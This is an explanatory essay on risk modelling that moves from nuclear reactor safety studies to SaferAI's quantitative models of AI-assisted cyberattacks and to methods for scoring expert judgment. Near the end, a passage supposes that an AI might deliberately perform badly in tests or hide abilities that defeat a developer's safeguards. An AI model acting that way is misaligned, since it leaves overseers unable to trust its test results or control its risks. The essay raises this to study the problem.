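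The reviewers did not object to expert guesses in principle. They noted that racetrack odds are also opinions, yet match the results remarkably well over many races. The team had guessed the probabilities of single steps, usually ones that experienced engineers knew well, rather than guessing the probability of a core melt directly. The reviewers worried most about steps nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of the steel vessel around the core. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that the method could show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than the operating record alone could establish.

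The Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, thought the error bounds might be understated, but not necessarily "greatly", according to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981). *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's figures were at most four times too optimistic and probably pessimistic. The industry stood to benefit from that conclusion, although one of the seven reviewers also worked at the institute.

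In a policy statement of January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it supported wider use of PRA in its decisions wherever the data were good enough. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, the agency's secretary, Chilk (1979), told staff to send out the study only with the critical review attached.

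### Three Mile Island

Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, told a House subcommittee on February 26 that the safety record of commercial reactors, which had run for about 440 reactor-years, supported the agency's approach. On March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

The accident began when pumps in the secondary cooling system failed. The backup pumps didn't deliver water either, because of an unauthorized maintenance procedure. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and the operators, misled by their instruments, shut down pumps that the core needed.

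Rasmussen's team had not listed this sequence. They had no branch for operators who misread an instrument and turned off the pumps, and the reactor they had studied came from a different manufacturer. But they had found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk than regulators had thought, and that less of it came from the sudden break of a large pipe, which designers had worried about most. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect these findings. Rasmussen's team had also predicted that the plant would contain severe core damage, and at Three Mile Island the melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel.

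The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says that the study "prophetically" identified the weaknesses behind the accident. The study did anticipate the kind of accident, but "prophetically" overstates how well it anticipated the details. The accident is also poor evidence about the overall probability of a core melt, because one melt in 440 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between about one in 80 and one in 17,000 reactor-years.

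### Putting expert judgments on record

The NRC's next big study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Its analysts still relied on experts where records were lacking, but used a formal procedure to question them. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, describe its principles: choose experts with diverse opinions, train them to avoid common biases, and document the results completely. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* says the procedure made possible a full analysis of uncertainty, which the 1975 study had lacked. The NRC also commissioned an outside review of the 1989 draft, having accepted that its review of the earlier study was inadequate.

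The results resembled those of 1975, though Bartel reports that the later team found the plants somewhat safer. That team had 15 more years of research and operating data, so the agreement is some evidence for the results. But both teams used the same kind of trees, so comparing their results would not reveal a type of accident that both had left out. The new procedure made it easier to see where the experts' judgments came from, but finding out whether the experts were reliable requires checking their estimates against known answers.

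### Why the regulator calls its decisions "risk-informed"

The NRC calls its approach to decisions "risk-informed", meaning that "risk insights are considered together with other factors". It chose this term over "risk-based", which would mean that a plant passes or fails on its calculated risk alone. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999) records the NRC's approval of a paper defining the risk-informed approach.

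Most of the other factors are older than PRA. Early regulators gave designers a list of accidents they considered credible, such as the break of a major coolant pipe, and required them to show that the plant could cope with each one. Designers could ignore accidents that were not on the list, such as a meteorite strike. Regulators also required generous safety margins and defense in depth, which means several barriers arranged so that no single failure releases radiation. These requirements are called deterministic because a plant has to meet them however unlikely the accident is.

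A guide the NRC published in 1998 shows how the two approaches work together. Suppose a plant's owner wants permission to test its backup pumps less often. Kadak (2008), in a lecture at MIT, lists the five conditions for such a change. The plant must still comply with the regulations, and it must keep its defense in depth and its safety margins. The calculated risk may rise only slightly, if at all, and the owner must monitor what happens afterward. The fault tree helps the owner assess the calculated risk, but the owner must still meet the other four conditions even if that risk is acceptable.

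The pump example shows why this is sensible. If the true share of common-cause failures is 20% and not 5%, the calculated risk is about four times too low, but that error does not weaken the building around the reactor. Defense in depth can also protect against accidents that nobody included in the tree. The containment building at Three Mile Island did not depend on anyone foreseeing what the operators would do.

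Fixed requirements also have drawbacks. NRC advisers warned that "arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" could keep useful risk information out of decisions, and said that concerns about defense in depth had delayed rules for software-based controls. At an NRC meeting on defense in depth, a speaker named Kress pointed out that it had no limit, since nobody had defined how much was enough for a plant. Still, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines and found that all five combine fixed guarantees with probabilities.

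### What the numbers are good for

An accident path that nobody lists contributes nothing to the calculated risk. Lewis and colleagues conceded that no tree can be complete, and said analysts should aim to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions. They were not convinced that Rasmussen's team had done this for fires, earthquakes or accidents started by people. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety claims, similarly complained that plant owners' calculations considered damage to the reactor core but left out the used fuel stored in pools nearby, and that the NRC had set no minimum standard for those calculations.

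Human behavior is also hard to represent as a tree of yes-or-no branches. At Browns Ferry the operators improvised and saved the reactor, while at Three Mile Island they made the accident worse. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the 1975 study gave operators too little credit for rescues and also overlooked some of their possible errors. They saw no easy way to balance the two.

Software makes the problem of dependence worse. Two copies of a pump may wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so both will fail if they receive an input that the programmers handled wrongly. In the pump calculation, the 5% would become nearly 100%, and the second copy would add almost no protection against such mistakes. Engineers can use two different programs, but then they have to estimate how often two teams of programmers will make the same mistake.

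Defenders of PRA answer that its main use is to rank a plant's weaknesses. Lewis and colleagues called it the best guide available to what matters for reactor safety, even though they distrusted its estimates of total risk. The 1975 study had traced the largest share of core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a check valve problem, which the affected plants had dealt with by 1978. The study also drew attention to the danger of losing all alternating-current power, though the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. Neither finding required an accurate probability of disaster, because the order of the risks stays the same even if every estimate in a tree is ten times too low.

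Some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose the same plant could also lose its cooling through a stuck valve, with a well-measured probability of 2 in 100,000. If 5% of pump failures have a common cause, the pumps are the bigger problem, at 5 in 100,000. If the share is 1%, the pumps' probability falls to 1 in 100,000 and the valve is the bigger problem. An analyst can recalculate the ranking for every plausible value of the share. If the pumps always come first, the owner should fix them without waiting for a better estimate. If the order changes, the analyst at least knows which missing number is worth measuring.

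A ranking of risks is most useful to someone who has already decided to run the plant and wants to make it safer. A regulator cannot tell from the ranking alone whether the plant is safe enough to run, because even the smallest risk on it could be too large.

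## Can AI risks be modelled in the same way?

Rasmussen's team had no record of core melts but plenty of records of pumps and valves. Analysts of AI-assisted crime are in a similar position. They have little data on what criminals can do with the newest AI, but government agencies and security firms have published years of figures on cyberattacks that didn't involve it. Analysts can use those figures to model the chain of events, then estimate how much AI changes each step. SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, published one of the first systematic attempts to do this in December 2025.

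### Building a model of one attack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, sort cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, which gives 560 possible combinations. They dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defense targets, and favored kinds of attack that had happened before. This left nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs diverting invoice payments to state hackers stealing weapons designs. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

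One scenario concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt it and demand payment. The team split the attack into steps, as in an event tree, and nine of the steps can fail. For gangs without AI, it estimated the probability that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did, and multiplied:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064

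It then estimated that ten such gangs each make 200 attempts a year, and that a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Some of these inputs have much better support than others. Two industry sources agree that about 30% of victims pay, but the figure of ten gangs comes from a chain of assumptions. The team assumed that there are 700 ransomware crews, about 200 of them are the right size, 40% of those attack companies of this size, and so on down to ten. The plausible range for the number of gangs is 1 to 40. Small errors in the steps also compound if they all go in the same direction. If each of the nine probabilities were 10% too high, their product would be too high by a factor of about 2.4.

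The team checked its baseline against outside data. If every ransomware crew earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. One analysis firm counted $813 million in 2024, which is decent support for the ransom figures. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model, and the rest is victims' recovery costs.

### Adding AI

To estimate what AI changes, the team used two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how often a gang with full access to an AI would succeed at a given step if a particular task were the hardest that the AI could reliably solve. The answers for easy and hard tasks link an AI's benchmark score to a probability of success at that step, so the same estimates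 can be used for later AI systems.

Some steps are only very loosely linked to the benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the team used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles indicate how good the gang's encryption would be. Many of the human experts found it hard to infer this chance from the benchmark.

The team also had to reduce each AI's results to a single "hardest task". The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which stood 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in the team's ranking of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The team then added the ranks from 1 upwards and stopped at 14, because adding 15 would have taken the total past 113. It therefore treated the 14th task as the hardest the system could do, even though the system had solved the 41st. Murray and colleagues concede that the procedure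 is imperfect. It probably understates what the system could do, though the system had also failed many of the easier tasks.

The model combines all this in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The probability of each step, the number of gangs, the number of attempts they make and the damage all depend on the benchmark scores. For every quantity, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer turns these answers into probability distributions. It then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculates the damage. Repeating this for 100,000 rounds produces a distribution of possible damage. Each round uses a single expert because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about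 the others, and mixing experts within a round would average out that pessimism.

### What the nine models found

These are the results for the small-company scenario, with estimates from a language model playing the experts:

| AI the gangs can use | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

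The $103 million cannot be compared directly with the $102 million baseline. The baseline is the product of the most likely values, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, which usually lies well below such a product. Multiplying the most likely values for late-2025 AI gives about $260 million, or two and a half times the baseline. No single input rises dramatically. The number of gangs goes from 10 to 12, their attempts from 200 to 215, and their chance of success from 6.4% to about 11%.

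The high estimate of the risk from late-2025 AI is 200 times the low one. A safeguard that halved this risk would be worth about $4 million a year under the low estimate and almost $900 million under the high one.

In seven of the nine scenarios, average damage was higher with late-2025 AI than without it. The largest relative increase was for the amateurs who divert invoices, because AI can already research victims and write personal emails to them. Average damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top state hackers. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools would mislead skilled hackers or get in their way.

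Part of that fall comes from how averages work. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the middle estimate doesn't change. For example, three equally likely values of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million average $37 million, while $5 million, $10 million and $15 million average $10 million. These two results don't show that AI makes state hackers less dangerous.

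### Language models as experts

Only the small-company scenario used human experts. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Each had to give 50 estimates, with reasons, in each of two rounds. The study took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for using language models this way more generally because they are cheap enough to use widely, fast enough to keep up with new threats, and able to produce thousands of estimates that others can reproduce and audit.

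On the scenario that both panels covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack were much further off, up to 70% lower than the human ones. Because these quantities are multiplied together, halving three of them makes the total an eighth as large. The human experts expected AI to increase total damage by much more than the simulated ones did, in some cases by more than ten times as much.

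Murray and colleagues summarize an earlier test in which the language model closely matched the more conservative of two groups of human experts. They therefore suspect that the totals for the other eight scenarios are too low.

Neither panel was fully consistent. The simulated experts sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve a harder task would help less, although they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones. One human panelist gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently ignoring the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI.

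The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because one language model simulated all five, so they all lacked the same information. The team also could not easily tell which panel was closer to the truth. No data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs, so the team could compare the simulated experts only with other opinions.

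A human specialist reviewed all the simulated estimates for plausibility. To test the review process, the team had changed three of twelve baseline probabilities and rewritten the reasons to fit. The reviewer objected to all three changes, which is encouraging, but the team had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. His objection to one change, from 70% to 90%, was only that the estimates felt "a little high".

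### Is it better to ask for the total?

A critic of SaferAI's work doubts that multiplying separate estimates works better than asking cybersecurity experts directly how much damage they expect from a new AI system. The number of attacks may jump once attacks pay well, and companies that lose enough money will improve their defenses. An expert who estimates the total damage can account for both effects, which separate estimates may miss.

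In the small-company scenario, 2,000 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success result in 128 successful attacks. If AI doubles the chance of success, there are 256, and if the extra profit then doubles the number of attempts, there are 512. If companies respond by bringing the chance of success back down to 6.4%, the number returns to 256. The experts could allow for such reactions when they estimate the number of gangs, but nothing in the network links that number to the chance of success. The team also holds defenses fixed because it expects attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders.

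SaferAI's researchers accept that the fixed picture is probably the biggest drawback of their models. They could add links between the quantities, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates could do more harm than good. They also doubt that experts would do better by estimating the total directly. Experts told them that narrow questions are easier to reason about, and some older research on elicitation found that splitting up a question gives better answers. With a broad question, two experts may disagree simply because each has a different attack in mind.

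The critic replied that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that a network designed by the organizers hides this disagreement. This seems right, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback. Splitting a step into specific methods leaves out some real possibilities that an expert judging the whole step might have allowed for.

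Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on AI risks, though SaferAI's researchers say they would like to run both and use the broad estimates to check the detailed ones. Until then, the better choice depends on what the estimate is for. There is little reason to trust the network over a direct estimate if only the total matters, but deciding which defense to strengthen requires the steps, because a total of $200 million doesn't show where the attackers usually fail.

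Both approaches require experts to estimate things they may have no way of knowing. The human panel disagreed about whether AI would create new ransomware gangs. Some experts thought the main barrier was acceptance by an established criminal network, which AI doesn't help with. One such network had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage without a network. Better knowledge of AI would not settle this disagreement, since it depends on how criminals decide whom to trust.

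Estimating attackers' costs can reduce the guesswork. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), whose work Murray and colleagues describe, used more than 12,000 real incidents to choose typical attacks. They asked experts which steps use at least a tenth of the attackers' resources, then measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. A tester can measure how much time an AI saves on a task, but not how many more people will turn to crime as a result.

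### Covering more kinds of harm

SaferAI's models cover nine scenarios in detail, all variations on attacks that already happen. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) aims to cover far more. Its method, as Murray and colleagues explain, starts from all of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and works through the harms that could follow. For each harm, it multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm occurs if someone does. It places the result in a wide band instead of giving an exact figure, and combines it with severity in a matrix of ten levels.

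Wide bands avoid the false precision of exact figures when the evidence is thin, but they don't remove the uncertainty. If an analyst knows each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. The method also produces so many scenarios that Murray and colleagues call the choice "potentially overwhelming", and an analyst who has hundreds of them can't spend eight weeks on each.

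Neither method helps much with harms nobody has thought of. SaferAI's team says new kinds of attack would require a different approach, since there is no baseline to start from. *Dark Speculation* attempts one by separating the scenario writers from the insurance underwriters. This helps because the people who invent a vivid catastrophe don't also decide how likely it is. But the underwriters would have even less to go on than SaferAI's experts, who at least knew how often ransomware attacks succeed today.

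### Which AI risks have usable models

Models of familiar kinds of cyberattack can now show where an estimate comes from and which input matters most, but they are not good enough to base a decision about releasing an AI system on. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and recommend the models for setting priorities. Even setting priorities requires care, because the two panels disagreed widely about the effect of AI. The scale also stops at a system that solves both benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities may already put it beyond that point.

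The cyber models make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. One model implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per gang will rise by enough for security firms to notice. However, in the small-company scenario, the simulated experts' most likely figure rises only from 200 attempts a year to about 250. That increase would be hard to detect in a field where the average ransom in one large survey halved in a year. A rise would also have many possible causes, because AI, attackers and defenders all change at once.

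Experts have estimated the risk of biological attacks, but with much less of a record to build on. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The fivefold increase would matter a great deal to a regulator, but experience is unlikely to confirm or refute it soon. Even if the true figure were 1.5%, there would be a 64% chance of thirty years without such an epidemic.

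There is no comparable model for loss of control. In 2025, SaferAI's team hoped that its method would extend to that risk, but it has since said that it is pursuing a very different and more qualitative approach. Loss of control has no baseline because people could not lose control of advanced AI before it existed. The tests are also harder to trust, since the system taking them is the one whose behavior is in doubt.

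Murray and colleagues point out that if developers fail to bring out an AI's full abilities in testing, or if the AI deliberately performs badly, every estimate that relies on its test scores will be too low. This is a common-cause failure, like two pumps stopping when their shared power supply fails. Nobody has data from which to estimate the chance that an AI has hidden abilities that defeat all of a developer's safeguards, but if it is 1%, the chance of losing all the safeguards is at least 1%, however many there are.

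## When can expert judgment be trusted?

Fault trees and attack models depend on experts for numbers that nobody has measured, and most experts are poor judges of how much they know. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields. The organizers knew the answers or learned them later. Each expert gave ranges as well as best guesses, and about three-quarters failed a statistical test of whether the true values fell inside their ranges as often as they should have. If all the experts had judged their uncertainty correctly, only about one in twenty would have failed.

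An organizer can respond by looking for the experts who pass, or by running the process so that everyone gives better answers. Methods of structured expert judgment try to do one or both.

### What makes an elicitation structured

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) require the organizer to consult more than one expert, avoid an unstructured round-table discussion, and ask questions that someone could in principle check against the facts. They call anything less formal unscientific. That is harsh, but an ordinary meeting can go wrong when the most senior person speaks first and the others adjust, because the minutes then record a consensus that nobody held beforehand.

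The question "How much will AI help bioterrorists?" is too vague to have an answer that anyone could check. A better question is what percentage of novices with access to a chatbot will complete three named laboratory tasks within eight weeks. Experts usually answer such a question with three figures, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who answers 2%, 10% and 35% thinks there is one chance in twenty that the true figure is below 2%, an even chance that it is below 10%, and one chance in twenty that it is above 35%.

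Hanea and colleagues cite research that found no correlation between people's credentials, or their colleagues' recommendations, and the quality of their judgments. They advise choosing experts who differ in age, experience and field. The usual advice is to use four to ten experts. One outlier can swing a group smaller than five, and beyond about twelve each extra person adds very little. Hanea and colleagues also prefer organizers who have no stake in the decision, but an AI developer that surveys its own staff about its own model does have one.

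The experts then write down their estimates and reasons before hearing anyone else's. With the reasons written down, others can correct a factual mistake or notice that two experts have read the question differently. Later critics can also see what an estimate is based on, which is why the NRC's 1990 reactor study put so much effort into documentation.

The best-known methods differ mainly in what happens next:

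| Method | How the experts interact | How their answers become one |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | They answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise, often several times | The organizer takes the median or average of the last round |
| IDEA | They answer privately, discuss the results with a facilitator and answer privately again | The organizer averages the second answers |
| Sheffield method (SHELF) | They answer privately, then discuss the question at length | The group agrees on one probability distribution |
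| Cooke's classical model | They answer separately, and also answer test questions | The organizer gives more weight to those who did well on the test |

The IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method, is named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes how the experts first study the problem alone, so that they bring different information to the discussion. SaferAI used this protocol for its ransomware panel. The Sheffield method goes further by asking the group for a shared answer, though its later versions use an average if the experts can't agree. A shared answer is easier to use, but it can hide a disagreement that the decision depends on.

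Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to show whether IDEA, the Sheffield method or Cooke's model works best for eliciting expert judgments. Only Cooke's model requires the experts to show that they are good at making such judgments.

### Scoring an expert

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the 1980s. If an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for 20 questions with known answers, these percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers should fall in the respective intervals.

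Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula that measures how far an expert's results are from this pattern. If *N* is the number of questions, *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the expected shares and *s*₁ to *s*₄ the actual ones, then

*T* = 2*N* [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

An empty interval counts as zero. If the truth falls in the four intervals 5, 5, 5 and 5 times, each actual share is 0.25, and

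*T* = 40 × [0.5 ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.25/0.45)] ≈ 20.4

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck. To find it, the organizer looks up *T* in the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. These are the scores for three experts:

| Answers in the four intervals | *T* | Calibration score |
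|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.15 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.43 | 0.00014 |

The third expert is badly overconfident, because half of the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. The second expert's ranges missed the true value on six of 20 questions, three times as often as they should have, yet the score of 0.10 would pass the usual 5% test. Twenty questions are enough to reveal gross overconfidence but too few to measure calibration precisely.

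An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organizer finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of this span that the expert's four intervals take up, the information score is

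*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

averaged over the questions. On a span from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, because those answers spread the probability evenly. Someone who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, and someone who answers 45, 50 and 55 about 1.76.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. In practice, calibration affects the weights far more than information does. The expert who scored 0.97 has about 7,000 times the calibration score of the one who scored 0.00014, and the second expert could not realistically make up for that by giving narrower ranges. To set the cut-off, the organizer tries different values and keeps the one at which the combined panel scores best when treated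 as a single expert. This can leave only one expert with any weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies, and in 12 of them the weighted panel was identical to its best single member.

The organizer then takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles is easier, but it can give absurd results. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends of their ranges gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely.

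### Do the weights help?

Performance weights outscored equal weights in 44 of 45 older studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that *T* and *I* defined both the weights and the measure of success, and that the organizers used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them.

The ideal test would compare the panel's answers to the questions that mattered with what eventually happened. Organizers can rarely do this, because they consulted experts on questions they couldn't answer otherwise. Colson and Cooke used the next best test on 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, in which panels of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 test questions. They weighted the experts using 80% of the test questions, scored the panel on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits if there are ten questions).

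Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001. The performance-weighted panel's combined score was typically about 1.4 times the equally weighted panel's, much less than the 3.4 times Colson and Cooke found when they judged the weights on the questions used to set them. In one study, San Diego, the performance-weighted panel scored less than half as high as the equally weighted one.

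Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42. Cooke was judging his own method, but the data are public and the result is hard to dismiss. The performance-weighted panels scored higher because their ranges were narrower, which the combined score rewards. Their average calibration score on the held-back questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Someone planning hospital budgets may accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for narrower ranges, but a regulator worried about a catastrophe has more reason to prefer the panel with the wider ranges.

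Critics of the method had tried a different test, holding back one question at a time. Clemen, who first raised the problem, found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against weighting. In their example, one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Weighting the experts by how well they fit the tosses gives them equal weight, so the panel's answer is 50%. If one tail is held back, the remaining tosses favor the first expert, who gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If a head is held back instead, the panel gives it the same 32% chance.

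Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that ten test questions cannot establish whether an expert is calibrated. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. A reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that they had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform.

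Ten questions are too few to separate a good expert from a slightly better one, but they are enough to identify someone whose 90% ranges miss half the time. That person would score about 0.01. Cooke and colleagues also have good evidence that the differences between experts are not just luck. They shuffled each panel's answers at random, so that every made-up expert had answers from several real ones, and repeated this 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, whereas luck would produce that result in only two or three studies.

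Organizers who can't find test questions can still get much of the benefit by asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues found that the usual shortcut, averaging the experts' best guesses, typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as this method and 1.65 times as large as combining the distributions with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the distributions, not from weighting experts by performance. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their best guesses averaged 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to the true figure of 200, with or without performance weights.

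Weighting helps most when a panel contains some very poor judges. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports the same pattern for panels of language models. Simple averaging was competitive when every model was strong, and Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some models were unreliable.

Agreement among experts is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analyzed 40 panels of at least ten experts. Experts whose ranges were right and wrong on the same questions as their colleagues' tended to be better calibrated in panels that were accurate overall, but worse calibrated in inaccurate panels. An organizer would therefore need to know that a panel was good before treating its agreement as reassuring.

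### Test questions for a catastrophe

All of these results concern experts who were tested on questions similar to the ones they had to judge. An ice-sheet specialist who forecasts sea-level rise can be tested on ice losses that other scientists have already measured, but nobody can test an AI specialist on past AI catastrophes. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that people struggle to give informed judgments when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. They expect baseline data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarcer as criminals adopt it.

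Cooke's score also works only for quantities, whose true values can fall inside or outside an expert's range. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so if an expert puts its probability between 0.1% and 2%, no single outcome could show that the range was wrong. Hanea and colleagues would use only the best estimate in calculations, but they still recommend asking for a range because it makes people think about how they could be mistaken. They admit that this benefit is a sensible intuition that few people have tested.

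An organizer could instead write test questions about events a few steps short of the harm. Before the tests on GPT-6 Astra, for example, someone could have asked experts how many of the replayed coding tasks would draw a severity-3 flag, or how often the model would attack outside targets in the UK institute's simulation. If experts did badly on such questions, there would be little reason to trust their judgment about anything worse. Even good answers would show only that they understand how a model behaves in tests, and a catastrophe also depends on attackers, defenders and luck.

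The answers to questions like these also tend to share a cause. If AI improves faster than an expert expects, the expert will probably underestimate many results at once, but the formula for *T* counts each miss as separate evidence. In the worst case Calleo simulated, the standard test failed 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

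A simple correction is to shrink *T* in proportion. If 20 questions are equivalent to only 12 independent ones, the overconfident expert's *T* falls from 20.4 to 12.3 and the calibration score rises from 0.00014 to about 0.007. This is still poor, but almost 50 times higher, so the expert's weight could change a great deal. Writing more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Calleo shows that if the correlation between every pair is at least 0.25, a set of any size is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions.

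### Checking forecasts about AI and biology

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on extinction, has since surveyed experts about AI-enabled biological risk in ways that allow some checking of their answers. In its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist's estimate of the yearly risk of a major epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% with more capable AI. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They and the generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 if AI had each of 13 possible capabilities.

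One of those capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a written test about fixing laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025, three months before the study came out. AI had probably achieved a second capability on the list.

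Taken literally, the specialists' answers implied that the relevant figure was already 1.5%, not 0.3%. But people who learn that AI passed a test years earlier than they expected may instead decide that the test is weaker evidence of danger than they had thought. The 1.5% depends on a link between doing well on a written test and helping someone start an epidemic, and the specialists' mistake about the date doesn't show whether they were right about that link.

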